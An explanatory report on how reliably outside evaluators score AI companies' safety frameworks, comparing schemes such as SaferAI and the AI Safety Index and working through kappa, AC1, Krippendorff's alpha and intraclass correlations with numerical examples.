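# Inter-rater reliability in scoring AI developers' safety practices

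## How are AI developers' safety practices scored?

Inter-rater reliability is the degree to which raters working separately give the same things the same scores. It matters wherever scores depend on judgment, as with exam essays or grant applications. Several organisations now publish scores or grades for how AI companies manage the risks of their systems. These also depend on judgment, because people read what the companies have written and decide how good it is. If a second group of competent readers would have ranked the companies differently, the published ranking partly reflects who the raters were.

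Much of what scorers read is safety frameworks. A safety framework is a company's published policy on how it identifies, assesses and limits severe risks from its AI systems, such as help with building a biological weapon, large cyberattacks, or loss of human control over a system. Anthropic calls its framework the Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI calls its own the Preparedness Framework.

In *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks*, Alaga, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) find that these frameworks usually have four components. Risk identification covers which harms the company is worried about and how an AI system could cause them. Risk assessment covers the tests the company will run for dangerous capabilities and the results that would count as crossing a threshold. Risk mitigation covers the safeguards for each level of capability, including "red lines" at which the company would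 stop. Risk governance covers who makes sure the company follows the framework. Actual frameworks vary a good deal around this pattern. The research organisation METR introduced the idea of such frameworks in 2023, and its *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) lists twelve companies that have published one. All twelve describe safeguards for deployment, but only eight state conditions under which they would halt development.

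Alaga and colleagues give several reasons for outsiders to grade these documents. Graders may find weaknesses that the company can fix. Public grades may also push companies to compete on safety, and they help people who cannot judge a technical policy themselves notice when a company oversells its own. They also argue that regulators might one day have to assess frameworks and should start practising. Regulators are now more or less in that position. California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a framework, with fines of up to $1 million per violation, and companies that sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI must supply one to the EU AI Office.

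### The main schemes

Every scheme has a rubric, the written criteria and scale levels that raters apply. A criterion, which some schemes call an indicator, is an item that raters score separately.

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with large-scale risks from technology, publishes the *AI Safety Index* (2026). For the July 2026 edition, seven outside experts read evidence on 37 indicators and gave nine companies letter grades in six domains. Anthropic came first, with a C+.

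SaferAI, another nonprofit, rates only developers' safety frameworks. In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) scored twelve frameworks for SaferAI on 65 weighted criteria, each from 0 to 100%. Total scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic.

The Foundation Model Transparency Index is an academic project that scores companies on disclosure, which is narrower than safety. In *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index*, Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) checked whether 13 companies disclose each of 100 items, from training data to whistleblower policy. The average score was about 41 points. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney each scored 14.

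In 2023 the White House secured eight voluntary commitments from leading AI companies. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) broke these into 30 yes/no indicators and scored 16 companies. OpenAI received 83% and Apple 13%.

Zach Stein-Perlman produced *AI Lab Watch* alone and published a redesigned scorecard in May 2025. He grouped his criteria into categories and weighted both the criteria and the categories by their current importance for safety. He stopped maintaining the site in September 2025.

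The sixth scheme is a rapid review from Cambridge. In October 2023 the British government published 42 best practices for AI companies, and within days 15 researchers scored six companies against them. *Rapid review finds leading AI companies are not meeting UK Government best practice* (Ó hÉigeartaigh, Lannquist and colleagues) reports percentages and letter grades, with Anthropic highest at 82% and Meta lowest at 48%.

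### Criteria and evidence

Evaluators of AI developers' safety practices have to choose criteria, collect evidence, score it, weight the criteria, combine the scores and publish the result. Two competent evaluators can disagree at any of these steps, including the first two, which come before any scoring.

Stelling and colleagues took their criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Wang and colleagues used the government's own wording, which is vague. For example, one indicator is whether a company takes steps to "protect children", and one reader may look for filters against abusive imagery while another looks for limits on young children's use of chatbots. A criterion can also be so broad that every company meets it. All six companies in the Cambridge review met "Conduct research to advance AI safety", and Ó hÉigeartaigh and colleagues suspected that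 the wording was the reason. Changing the criteria can change scores even when companies' practices stay the same. The average score on the Transparency Index fell from 58 to 41 between 2024 and 2025. Wan and colleagues interpreted this as declining transparency, but they had also rewritten many of the indicators, which may explain some of the fall.

The people designing the assessment then decide what counts as evidence. For example, Anthropic described open-ended red-teaming (attacking one's own model to find unforeseen faults) in a 2022 publication. If the company's current framework does not mention it, a rater has to decide whether to credit it, since it may be standing practice or an abandoned experiment. SaferAI's first ratings, in 2024, drew on all public documents. Stelling and colleagues later used only frameworks, partly because large companies publish more and could score higher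 simply for that reason. Wang and colleagues used only what companies themselves had released and excluded press reports, which the Future of Life Institute accepts. The Institute also surveyed the nine companies it assessed, and five responded.

Nondisclosure is a problem for all of them. Wang and colleagues give a zero when their search finds no sufficient documentation, so a company that does the work without disclosing it gets the same score as one that does nothing.

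### Scales

In the scoring step, the rater matches the evidence to a level on a scale. How much raters can disagree depends a good deal on the kind of scale.

Wang and colleagues chose yes/no scoring because narrow questions leave less room for subjective judgment and scorers have only one threshold to apply. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2023), which covers the first edition of that index, adds that simple indicators overlap less. Yes/no scoring loses information, however, since a company that barely meets the threshold gets the same point as one that far exceeds it. It also still requires some judgment. To pass the indicator on "empowering" trust and safety teams, for example, a company had to identify such a team and show that it gave the team adequate resources or authority. Scorers can disagree about what is adequate, and that disagreement changes the score by a full point.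 The Cambridge researchers reduced the effect of such disagreements by adding a middle level, "maybe meets best practice", worth one point out of two.

SaferAI's percentage scale has seven levels: 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%. Raters who choose neighbouring levels differ by at most 25 percentage points, but there are six boundaries on which they can disagree, and Stelling and colleagues concede that the one between "partially addressed" and "moderately addressed" is not always sharp. Percentages can also suggest more precision than anyone has claimed. When Stein-Perlman announced his scorecard in *New scorecard evaluating AI companies on safety*, a reader asked what a score of 37% or 50% meant. Stein-Perlman had already written that he did not "feel great about the numbers", though he thought them better than any existing substitute.

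Grading in the AI Safety Index is coarser. Each reviewer gives one letter grade to a whole domain, which contains four to ten indicators, and decides which of them matter most. Two reviewers may agree on every fact in the evidence sheet and still give a B and a D, because one puts more weight on external testing and the other on bug bounties. The Institute acknowledges this tension between expert discretion and consistency.

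### One sentence, two scores

One of SaferAI's criteria shows how people who both follow the rubric can disagree. It reads "Risk tolerance is at least qualitatively defined for all risks", where risk tolerance means the maximum risk a company is willing to accept. To satisfy the criterion, the company must set out its risk tolerance clearly and explicitly for each domain of risk, though it may do so in words, for instance by describing a scenario.

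A company might write, to use an invented example, "We will not deploy a model that poses an unacceptable risk of mass casualties from biological weapons or of severe disruption to critical infrastructure, and we take comparable care with other serious risks."

The first rater gives 25%, the level for a criterion that is "partially addressed with limited information". She considers the sentence nearly circular, because a tolerance should specify which risks are unacceptable, and the company has only promised not to accept unacceptable risks. The sentence also doesn't quantify "severe", and "comparable care" sets no limit.

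The second rater gives 50%, a score that requires "decent information" and a structured approach but allows important gaps. He points out that the criterion explicitly allows a tolerance to be stated in words. The company has named two outcomes, tied each to a domain, and attached a firm consequence, writing "will not" rather than "may decide not to". The important gap is the omission of loss of control.

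Neither rater has misread the rubric, and both can cite precedent from the real scores. Google DeepMind received 10% on this criterion for writing of "heightened risk of severe harm" without defining the terms, which favours the stricter reading. xAI received 50% for a tolerance that covered misuse but not loss of control. That resembles the second rater's case, except that xAI gave numbers (more than one hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damages). Meta received 75% for describing catastrophic outcomes in each of its domains. The invented sentence falls somewhere among these, and a further written rule (say, that undefined adjectives cap the score at 25%) would probably lead the two raters to agree.

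Such a gap matters more if it repeats. If all 65 criteria counted equally, a 25-point difference on one of them would change a company's total by less than half a point. Isolated disagreements in both directions tend to cancel out, but a rater who distrusts undefined adjectives will distrust them throughout, and those gaps add up.

### Weights, totals and headlines

Raters who agree on every score can still disagree about the total if they weight the scores differently. A company that scores 75% on whistleblower protection and 25% on testing for dangerous capabilities gets 50% with equal weights, but 37.5% if testing counts three times as much. Stelling and colleagues gave their four dimensions equal weight and weighted individual criteria by how important they thought each one was. Giving every item one point, as the Transparency Index does, is also a weighting, because it counts disclosure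 of the water used in training as much as disclosure of the measures against model theft.

The Future of Life Institute converts letter grades to grade points (4.0 for an A, 0 for an F), averages the reviewers' grades within each domain, and then averages the domains. With two reviewers, a published C could come from two Cs or from a B and a D, and readers cannot tell which because the Institute keeps individual grades confidential. Stelling and colleagues sometimes use the higher of two scores instead of the mean, when a company can achieve the same goal in different ways, such as testing a model itself or paying someone else to test it.

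Reviews of AI developers' safety practices often convert numerical scores into letter grades. In the Cambridge review, 80% was the line between a B and a C. Anthropic's 82% corresponds to 69 of 84 possible points, so a reader who scored three of the 42 practices one step lower would have given it 79% and a C. The press mostly reports the letter grade. Kulp (2025), in *It's 'kind of jarring'*, presented the Safety Index as an unflattering report card for companies. eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) was more careful, noting that the scores do not certify how safely any model performs.

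Some publishers release the evidence behind a company's total score. Stelling and colleagues scored twelve companies on 65 criteria and released a quotation and their reasoning for each of the 780 scores. Readers who doubt a score can check it against the quoted passage.

### Agreement on a wrong score

Validity is separate from reliability. A score is valid if it measures what it is meant to measure, in this case how safely a company acts.

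xAI committed in its framework to sharing the results of its model evaluations, and yet it released its model Grok 4 without a model card, the document in which developers normally report such results. Two raters who score only the framework will both credit the commitment. Their agreement is perfect, and as a measure of what xAI does, both scores are wrong. Stelling and colleagues raise this case themselves and are clear that they score commitments rather than conduct. The gap is probably not peculiar to xAI. Independent experts wrote the *Second key update* (2025) to the International AI Safety Report, which Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources has on its website, and their key findings include that companies' implementation of their frameworks can be mixed. The error can also run the other way, when a company does more than it writes down.

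A scoring rule can also lead raters to agree on scores that don't reflect a company's practices. Wang and colleagues gave 14 of the 16 companies they scored full marks for watermarking AI-generated sound and images, many of them because they make no models that produce either. Raters who know this rule have no reason to disagree about those companies, but the full marks don't measure watermarking. Wang and colleagues also decided to reward constructive steps even where a company's other conduct contradicted them. They therefore credited Meta with protecting children for its partnerships with child-safety organisations, although end-to-end encryption on Meta's platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

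Unreliable scores are also a validity problem, because when two raters give the same company 25% and 50% on the same criterion, at least one of them is wrong. But agreement doesn't make scores valid, and designers can raise it simply by choosing easier questions. Raters will rarely disagree about whether a company has published a whistleblowing policy, for example, but are much more likely to disagree about whether its employees would dare to use it, which is closer to what people want to know.

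## What does kappa measure, and when does it mislead?

The simplest measure of inter-rater reliability is the agreement rate, the share of company-criterion pairs to which two raters gave the same score. It is hard to interpret because raters can agree often even when their scores have nothing to do with the companies. For example, if two raters each fail 90% of the pairs and pass the other 10%, choosing at random, they will agree on about 82% of pairs.

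In 1960 the psychologist Jacob Cohen proposed kappa, a coefficient that corrects for agreement expected by chance. Statisticians have since produced many variants, which Banerjee, Capozzoli and colleagues (1999) review in *Beyond kappa*.

### Kappa from a two-by-two table

Take two raters who each answer yes or no for the same 100 company-criterion pairs (the numbers are invented).

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
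|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 25 | 15 | 40 |
| Rater A: no | 5 | 55 | 60 |
| Total | 30 | 70 | 100 |

The raters agree on 25 + 55 = 80 pairs, so observed agreement is 0.80. Expected agreement is the average agreement if someone shuffled Rater B's 100 answers at random among the pairs. Rater A said yes to 40% of pairs, so on average 40% of B's 30 yeses, or 12, would match a yes from A. Likewise, 60% of B's 70 noes, or 42, would match a no from A. Expected agreement is therefore (12 + 42) / 100 = 0.54.

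Kappa is the agreement beyond this level, divided by the most there could have been:

kappa = (observed − expected) / (1 − expected) = (0.80 − 0.54) / (1 − 0.54) = 0.57

Kappa is 1 when the raters agree on everything, 0 when they agree as often as the shuffled answers would, and negative when they agree less often than that. It also equals 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, which is sometimes easier to follow. Here the raters disagreed on 20 pairs and shuffling would have given 46 disagreements, so kappa is again 1 − 20/46, or 0.57.

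### The 2023 Transparency Index

For its first edition, *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports an agreement rate of 85.2% and a kappa of 0.67. These cover 1,000 company-criterion pairs (ten companies on 100 yes/no indicators), before the researchers discussed their disagreements. The expected agreement follows from the two figures:

expected = (observed − kappa) / (1 − kappa) = (0.852 − 0.67) / 0.33 = 0.55

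So raters with the same habits but no information about the companies would have agreed on about 55% of pairs and disagreed on roughly 450 of the 1,000. The researchers disagreed on 148, about a third as many.

The expected agreement of 55% is plausible given the index's results. Companies scored 37 out of 100 on average in the final version. If both researchers had awarded points at that rate, expected agreement would have been 0.37² + 0.63², or 53%. An expected agreement of 55% corresponds to a rate of about 34%. First-round scores may well have been a little lower than the final ones, since the researchers often disagreed because one of them had overlooked relevant information, which usually means the company misses a point. Company rebuttals later added about one point to the average.

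### Criteria that nearly every company fails

Kappa behaves differently when almost all the answers are the same. Suppose two raters apply a demanding criterion to 100 companies.

| | Rater B: yes | Rater B: no | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rater A: yes | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| Rater A: no | 2 | 94 | 96 |
| Total | 3 | 97 | 100 |

The raters agree on 95 of 100 cases. Expected agreement is 0.04 × 0.03 + 0.96 × 0.97 = 0.932, and kappa is (0.95 − 0.932) / (1 − 0.932), or 0.26 before rounding the intermediate figures. If the same 95% agreement had come from 47 joint yeses and 48 joint noes, kappa would have been 0.90. Statisticians call this the kappa paradox or the prevalence problem, where prevalence is the share of cases that have the feature being rated.

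Kappa is low here because the raters disagreed 5 times, and shuffling their answers would produce only 6.8 disagreements on average. Most of their agreement consists of saying no to companies that nearly anyone would fail. They agreed poorly on the companies that might pass. They gave seven yeses between them, but only one company got a yes from both.

Kappa is also unstable in such data. If Rater B had scored no on the one item that both raters scored yes, kappa would have fallen from 0.26 to −0.03. If B had instead agreed with A on one more yes, kappa would have risen to 0.48.

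This matters for AI safety scores because companies' scores on many criteria cluster near zero. In the scores that Stelling and colleagues produced for SaferAI, all twelve companies got between 0 and 10% for committing to a process that would identify new kinds of risk. No company got more than 10% for feeding the results of red-teaming into its risk models. The median score for having an executive risk officer was 0%, and only Anthropic documented a comparable position.

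Suppose two raters answer the risk officer criterion with yes or no for twelve companies. If both say yes for Anthropic and no for the other eleven, kappa is 1. If one of them decides that Anthropic's position is not close enough to count, they still agree on eleven of the twelve companies, but kappa falls to 0. If both decide that, they agree on all twelve, but kappa is undefined because expected agreement is 100% and the formula divides zero by zero.

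Kappa can be zero even when raters agree on almost every item. *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026), a scoring exercise from a neighbouring field, rates the usability of AI models for satellite and map data. Its raters agreed on 13 of 14 models for one attribute and on all 14 for another, yet the paper reports a kappa of 0.00 for both. The second zero must be a convention, because kappa under complete agreement is either 1 or undefined.

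One way around this problem is to pool all the criteria and calculate a single kappa, as the Transparency Index did. Pooling makes the answers more balanced, but the pooled kappa can be high even when the scores don't distinguish between companies. If ten companies all meet one criterion and all fail another, two raters who score all 20 company-criterion pairs correctly have a pooled kappa of 1, although they agree only on which criterion is harder to meet. In the 2023 index, no company earned a point on 18 of the 100 indicators, so some of the pooled kappa of 0.67 probably reflects this kind of agreement. Working out how much would require kappas or raw counts for each indicator.

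### The dispute over AC1

In *Computing inter-rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement*, Gwet (2008) argues that kappa's expected agreement is wrong when prevalence is very high or very low. In one of his examples, two raters classify 125 people and agree on 118 positives and no negatives, for an agreement rate of 94.4%. Scott's pi, a close relative of kappa that calculates expected agreement from the raters' average rate of positives, is −0.03, which Gwet considers the opposite of what anyone would expect.

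Gwet's alternative, AC1, uses the same formula as kappa but calculates expected agreement differently. Gwet assumes that a rater either knows the correct answer or picks one at random. Two raters can then agree by chance only when at least one of them is guessing, and in those cases their answers match half the time. Nobody can observe how often raters guess, so Gwet estimates it from how evenly the answers divide. If p is the average share of yeses, his estimate is 4p(1 − p), which is 1 when half the answers are yes and close to 0 when nearly all are the same. Expected agreement is half of that, 2p(1 − p).

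In the example with 94 joint noes, p is 0.035 and expected agreement is 0.068, so AC1 is (0.95 − 0.068) / (1 − 0.068), or 0.95. AC1 is also much steadier than kappa. The two changes by Rater B that moved kappa to −0.03 and 0.48 would have moved AC1 to 0.94 and 0.96. For Gwet's 125 people, AC1 is 0.94.

Gwet tested the coefficients on simulated data with a prevalence of 95% and two raters who each guessed 5% of the time. On average, kappa underestimated the true reliability by 32 to 39%, and AC1 by less than 1%. However, the simulation assumes his own model of how raters behave, and "true reliability" is as he defines it. That model assumes that two raters who are both certain never disagree; his table of the model has zeros in the cells for that case. This may be an acceptable simplification for a medical diagnosis, where there is a fact to get right, but it seems a poor one for safety frameworks.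 In the previous section, two raters gave an imprecise statement of risk tolerance 25% and 50%. Neither was guessing, since each had a reason for the score and would give it again.

The assumption that guesses split evenly is also doubtful here, and Gwet himself acknowledges that it may not always hold. In schemes that give zero whenever the rater finds no evidence, a rater who is unsure or hasn't looked properly will tend to write zero. If two careless raters each say yes to 4% of companies at random, they will agree on about 92% of companies. Their kappa will be around 0, which is fair because they chose at random, but their AC1 will be around 0.92.

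Defenders of kappa don't accept that there is a paradox. *Measuring agreement among several raters classifying subjects into one or more (hierarchical) categories* (2023) describes the view of Kraemer and colleagues, who wrote in 2002 that it is hard for any measure to be reliable in a very homogeneous population. If nearly all companies fail a criterion, raters have few differences to detect, and a low kappa correctly reflects this.

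Several comparisons favour AC1. Zec and colleagues (2017), in *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, plotted kappa and AC1 against prevalence and found that kappa began to drop noticeably once prevalence passed 60%, while AC1 stayed near the observed agreement. *Better to be in agreement than in bad company* (2022) compared many coefficients on a million two-by-two tables and also rated AC1 well above kappa. But its benchmark was the G index, which fixes expected agreement at 50% whatever the raters do. Any coefficient that follows the raw agreement rate will look good by that standard, so the result assumes much of what is in dispute. *Multi-Label Agreement* (2026) cites simulations in which AC1 varied less from sample to sample than several versions of kappa. That stability is an advantage with small samples, but it doesn't show that AC1 measures the right thing.

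Vach and Gerke (2023) object that replacing kappa with AC1 changes the quantity being measured rather than improving the estimate of it. They seem to be right. AC1's expected agreement, 2p(1 − p), is the rate at which two unrelated raters would *disagree* if each answered yes for a share p of the companies, so the two coefficients move in opposite directions as answers become more one-sided. AC1 and the raw agreement rate are reasonable measures of how often a second rater would give the same score. Kappa comes closer to measuring whether raters can tell the companies that meet a criterion from those that don't. Anyone who wants to rank companies needs to know this, but when only one company in twelve meets a criterion, there may be too little data to tell.

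### Weighted kappa and uneven scales

Ordinary kappa treats all disagreements alike. On SaferAI's scale of 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 and 100%, a 0 against a 10 would count as much as a 0 against a 100. Cohen (1968), in *Weighted kappa*, introduced a version that gives partial credit for near misses. One assigns a size to each possible gap between two scores, and then

weighted kappa = 1 − (average observed gap) / (average gap expected by chance)

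The expected gap comes from shuffling one rater's scores, as before. The result depends on how one measures gaps, and an uneven scale allows at least two natural ways. Scores of 0 and 10 are one step apart by rank, and so are scores of 25 and 50. The gaps in percentage points are 10 and 25, so the disagreement in the middle of the scale counts two and a half times as much. Many analysts square the gaps so that large disagreements dominate, which makes the 25-point gap count more than six times as much as the 10-point gap.

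In an invented example, two raters score 100 pairs using four levels (0, 10, 25 and 50), and each rater gives every level to 25 pairs. They agree on 80 pairs. The 20 disagreements, ten in each direction, are all between 0 and 10 in one version and all between 25 and 50 in the other.

| How gaps count | Disagreements at 0/10 | Disagreements at 25/50 |
|---|---|---|
| All alike (ordinary kappa) | 0.73 | 0.73 |
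| By rank | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| By percentage points | 0.90 | 0.76 |
| By squared percentage points | 0.97 | 0.82 |

The choice of weights should depend on what the scores are for. SaferAI averages percentages into a company's total, so weighting by percentage points reflects how much a disagreement changes the published result. But Stelling and colleagues placed levels close together at the ends of the scale because they thought distinguishing absence from minimal presence required more precision. Someone who wants to check whether raters can make that distinction should weight by rank, or look separately at disagreements between 0 and 10, because percentage weights count them very little.

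Squared weights can also hide a poorly defined boundary between levels. In *How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?*, the raters' disagreements about access and deployment were consistently between levels 2 and 3. Kappa with squared weights was 0.91, and the paper describes these disagreements as minor calibration differences. They may have been small, but repeated disagreement at a single boundary usually means that the rubric doesn't define that boundary well enough, and a high weighted kappa gives the rubric's writers no reason to check.

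Weighted kappa also needs a minimum of 20 to 100 cases to be valid, depending on the number of levels in the scale, according to simulations by Cicchetti and Fleiss in *Comparison of the Null Distributions of Weighted Kappa and the C Ordinal Statistic*. With twelve companies, a weighted kappa for a single SaferAI criterion would have too few cases to meet even the lower minimum.

### Several raters and missing scores

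Cohen's kappa is for two raters. With more, the usual choice is Fleiss' kappa, introduced in 1971, though one can also average Cohen's kappa over every pair of raters. Fleiss' kappa measures agreement on each item as the share of rater pairs that agree. If four of seven reviewers say a company meets a criterion and three say it doesn't, six of the 21 pairs agree on yes and three agree on no, so agreement on that item is 9/21, or 43%. Observed agreement is the average over all items. Expected agreement is the sum of the squares of each answer's share of all ratings.

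Despite its name, Fleiss' kappa extends Scott's pi rather than Cohen's kappa, because it pools the raters. It uses only the number of raters who chose each answer, so different people can score different companies, provided every item has the same number of scores. But because it ignores who gave which score, it can't show that one reviewer was harsher than the rest.

Krippendorff's alpha also allows for missing scores. These are common on expert panels, where a reviewer with no background in information security may prefer not to grade it. Alpha is 1 minus the ratio of observed to expected disagreement, and it uses every item that at least two raters scored. The small example below uses invented scores.

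| | Rater 1 | Rater 2 | Rater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company A | yes | yes | yes |
| Company B | no | no | – |
| Company C | yes | no | no |
| Company D | no | – | – |

Company D drops out because it has only one score and there is nothing to compare it with. That leaves eight scores, four yes and four no. The raters agree completely on companies A and B. On company C, two of the three pairs of raters disagree. Weighting each company by its number of scores gives an observed disagreement of (3 × 2/3) / 8 = 0.25. Two of the eight scores drawn at random would differ with a probability of 4/7, or 0.57. Alpha is 1 − 0.25/0.57, which is 0.56.

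For scales with more than two levels, alpha measures how far apart two ratings are instead of only whether they match. Analysts who treat SaferAI's percentages as ordinary numbers would square the differences between ratings and face the same choice as with weighted kappa.

Fleiss' kappa and alpha also have the prevalence problem. For the 100 companies with 94 joint noes, both are 0.26, as is Cohen's kappa. Alpha also doesn't account for why scores are missing. If reviewers skip the criteria they find hardest to judge, alpha measures their agreement on the easier ones.

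### Where "substantial" comes from

*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* calls its kappa of 0.67 "substantial agreement" and cites Landis and Koch (1977), who proposed the label in *The Measurement of Observer Agreement for Categorical Data*. On their scale, agreement is poor below 0, slight from 0 to 0.20, fair from 0.21 to 0.40, moderate from 0.41 to 0.60, substantial from 0.61 to 0.80, and almost perfect from 0.81 to 1.

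Landis and Koch's paper is mainly about statistical tests, and it introduces the labels in passing. Its example is a pair of neurologists, one in Winnipeg and one in New Orleans, who sorted the same patient records into four classes, ranging from certain multiple sclerosis to doubtful or none. They agreed on 64 of 149 Winnipeg patients and 33 of 69 New Orleans patients. Landis and Koch wanted consistent words for discussing these data. They offered no evidence for the boundaries between labels, which they called "clearly arbitrary", and recommended them only as benchmarks for that example. Even there the boundaries don't fit very neatly, because the kappa for the Winnipeg patients is 0.208, which falls between "slight" and "fair" unless it is rounded.

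Shared labels have some value, since few readers know whether a kappa of 0.67 is good, but the same quality of scoring can earn very different labels. Agreement of 95% was "fair" in the example where nearly every company failed, and would have been "almost perfect" with balanced answers. In the weighted example, scoring with 20 disagreements between 0 and 10 counted as "substantial" agreement under ordinary kappa and "almost perfect" under all three weighted versions.

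Changing the coefficient can also change the label. *A comparison of Cohen's Kappa and Gwet's AC1 when calculating inter-rater reliability* reports that one pair of raters diagnosing schizoid personality disorder had a kappa of 0.565, which is "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, and an AC1 of 0.757, which would be "substantial". *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* warns against applying these labels to AC1, because its values aren't comparable with kappa's.

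The labels also don't depend on how the scores will be used. The 2023 index had 148 disagreements over ten companies, or about 15 per company, on a total of 100 points. That level of agreement is good enough to separate Meta, with 54, from Amazon, with 12. But OpenAI and Stability AI finished one point apart, and "substantial" agreement is no reason to believe that another pair of researchers would have ranked them in the same order.

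### Why 1,000 pairs are not 1,000 observations

A kappa calculated from a limited number of scores is uncertain, so it should be reported with a confidence interval. For the 2023 index, a common approximation to the standard error is the square root of 0.852 × 0.148 / 1,000, divided by 1 minus the expected agreement. This gives a standard error of 0.025 and a 95% confidence interval from about 0.62 to 0.72.

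That calculation treats the 1,000 pairs as independent, but disagreements cluster by company and by indicator. A researcher who misses one of a company's documents may get several of its indicators wrong, and one who reads an indicator more strictly than a colleague will probably disagree with that colleague about several companies. *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* reports that most disagreements came from overlooked information or different interpretations of an indicator. The 1,000 pairs therefore carry less information than 1,000 independent ones would.

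As a rule of thumb, survey statisticians estimate that clustering multiplies the variance by 1 + (m − 1)r, where m is the number of observations in each cluster and r is the correlation between them. The index has 100 indicators per company. If disagreements within a company had a correlation of only 0.05 (an assumed figure), the factor would be 5.95, and the 1,000 pairs would carry about as much information as 170 independent ones. The interval would widen to roughly 0.55 to 0.79, from "moderate" to just below "almost perfect". This calculation ignores the clustering by criterion.

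A better method is to treat the company as the unit. This means removing all of one company's scores, recalculating kappa, restoring the scores, and repeating this for each company. The spread of the results gives a standard error. Gwet describes this technique, the jackknife, for individual participants, and it also works for whole companies. With ten or twelve companies the estimate will be rough, but it won't overstate the sample size.

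Software can produce a misleading confidence interval even where independence holds. Fleiss published a standard error for his kappa that is correct only if the raters have no agreement beyond chance, so it is valid only for testing that hypothesis. *Large sample variance of Fleiss generalized kappa* finds that researchers routinely use it to express precision and that packages such as SPSS have implemented it.

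The meaning of the interval also depends on what population the rated items represent. The usual formulas treat the items as a random sample from a larger population, and Gwet adds a factor that shrinks the variance as the sample approaches the whole population. SaferAI scored all twelve companies that had published a framework. If those twelve are the entire population, there is no sampling error for the interval to measure. If they stand in for frameworks that companies will write in future, the interval is meaningful, but twelve is a small and hardly random sample.

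Readers of a published ranking should care most about whether other raters would have produced the same scores. Gwet pointed out in *Variance Estimation of Nominal-Scale Inter-Rater Reliability with Random Selection of Raters* (2008) that existing variance formulas accounted for the choice of items but not the choice of raters. Adding criteria or companies doesn't fill that gap. If the same two people score everything, their data yield one kappa and can't show how much another pair's kappa would have differed.

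## What does the intraclass correlation say about panel grades?

For numerical scores, such as the grade points that the AI Safety Index averages, the usual measure of inter-rater reliability is the intraclass correlation (ICC), the share of the variance in the scores that comes from real differences between the things scored:

ICC = variance between companies / (variance between companies + error variance)

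If a panel's grades have an ICC of 0.80, differences between the companies account for 80% of the variance and the raters account for the rest.

Nobody knows what grade a company deserves, so statisticians define its true score as the average it would get from every rater who might have scored it. A mistake that all of them would make is part of the true score, so neither the ICC nor kappa can detect it.

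The formula also leaves open what error is. Shrout and Fleiss (1979), in *Intraclass Correlations*, distinguished six forms of the ICC and complained that researchers often failed to report which one they had used. McGraw and Wong (1996), in *Forming Inferences About Some Intraclass Correlation Coefficients*, later defined ten. Shrout and Fleiss calculated all six of theirs for the same data, in which four raters score six targets:

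| What counts as error | One rater | Mean of four raters |
|---|---|---|
| All differences between raters, if each target had its own raters | 0.17 | 0.44 |
| All differences between raters, with the same raters throughout (absolute agreement) | 0.29 | 0.62 |
| Only differences that change the gaps between targets (consistency) | 0.71 | 0.91 |

The same panel's scores can produce an ICC of 0.17 in one report and 0.91 in another, depending on which form of the ICC is used. In Shrout and Fleiss's example, the values differ this much mainly because some raters were much harsher than others. A textbook chapter, *Intraclass Correlation*, reprints the scores with each rater's average, which ranges from 2.50 to 7.67. Shrout and Fleiss's figures imply that differences in severity make up about 59% of the total variance, and differences between the targets only 29%.

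### Three reviewers and five companies

In a hypothetical panel, three raters grade five companies on the grade-point scale, where a B is 3.0 and a C is 2.0. Rater B always gives half a point less than Rater A, and Rater C always gives half a point more.

| | Rater A | Rater B | Rater C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company 1 | 3.0 | 2.5 | 3.5 |
| Company 2 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.0 |
| Company 3 | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.5 |
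| Company 4 | 1.0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| Company 5 | 0.5 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | 1.8 | 1.3 | 2.3 |

Each company's average grade equals the grade Rater A gave it. These averages differ from the overall mean of 1.8 by 1.2, 0.7, 0.2, −0.8 and −1.3. The squares of these differences add up to 4.3, and dividing by 4 (one less than the number of companies) gives a variance between companies of 1.075. The raters' averages of 1.8, 1.3 and 2.3 have a variance of 0.25. No variance remains, because the company and the rater together determine each grade.

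The consistency ICC excludes differences in severity, so the error variance is zero and the ICC is 1.075 / 1.075, or 1.00. The absolute-agreement ICC includes severity as error, which gives 1.075 / (1.075 + 0.25), or 0.81 for one rater. If the panel publishes the average of the three raters' grades, the error variance falls to a third, and the absolute-agreement ICC is 1.075 / (1.075 + 0.083), or 0.93.

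Real grades would also have a remainder, because reviewers make mistakes and have views about particular companies. A reviewer who is generally lenient may be hard on companies that work with the military. When each reviewer grades each company only once, nobody can separate the effect of these views from mistakes, and both forms of the intraclass correlation count them together as error.

Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen (2019), in *Intraclass correlation*, recommend calculating all three single-rater forms instead of choosing a model in advance. Raters differ systematically in severity if consistency is higher than absolute agreement, but not if all three values are nearly equal. For the invented panel, the values are 1.00 for consistency, 0.81 for absolute agreement and 0.80 for the form that assumes separate raters for each company. Calculating all three is a good way to check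 a panel for differences in severity, but it also lets whoever publishes the scores choose among three numbers. Ten Hove, Jorgensen and Van der Ark (2022), in *Selecting an Intraclass Correlation Coefficient for Interrater Reliability*, warn that researchers can search for the coefficient that makes their method look good, and recommend choosing one based on the intended use of the scores.

### Rankings, grades and trends

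All three invented raters put the companies in the same order, so any one of them would produce the same ranking. The consistency form of the intraclass correlation is the right one for a claim about ranking.

Consistency is slightly stricter than agreement on ranking, because raters must also agree on the gaps between companies. *A Guideline of Selecting and Reporting Intraclass Correlation Coefficients for Reliability Research* (Koo and Li, 2016) explains that consistency allows one rater's scores to differ from another's by a constant. A fourth rater who gave every company exactly half of Rater A's grade would produce the same ranking, but the consistency between the two raters would be only 0.80.

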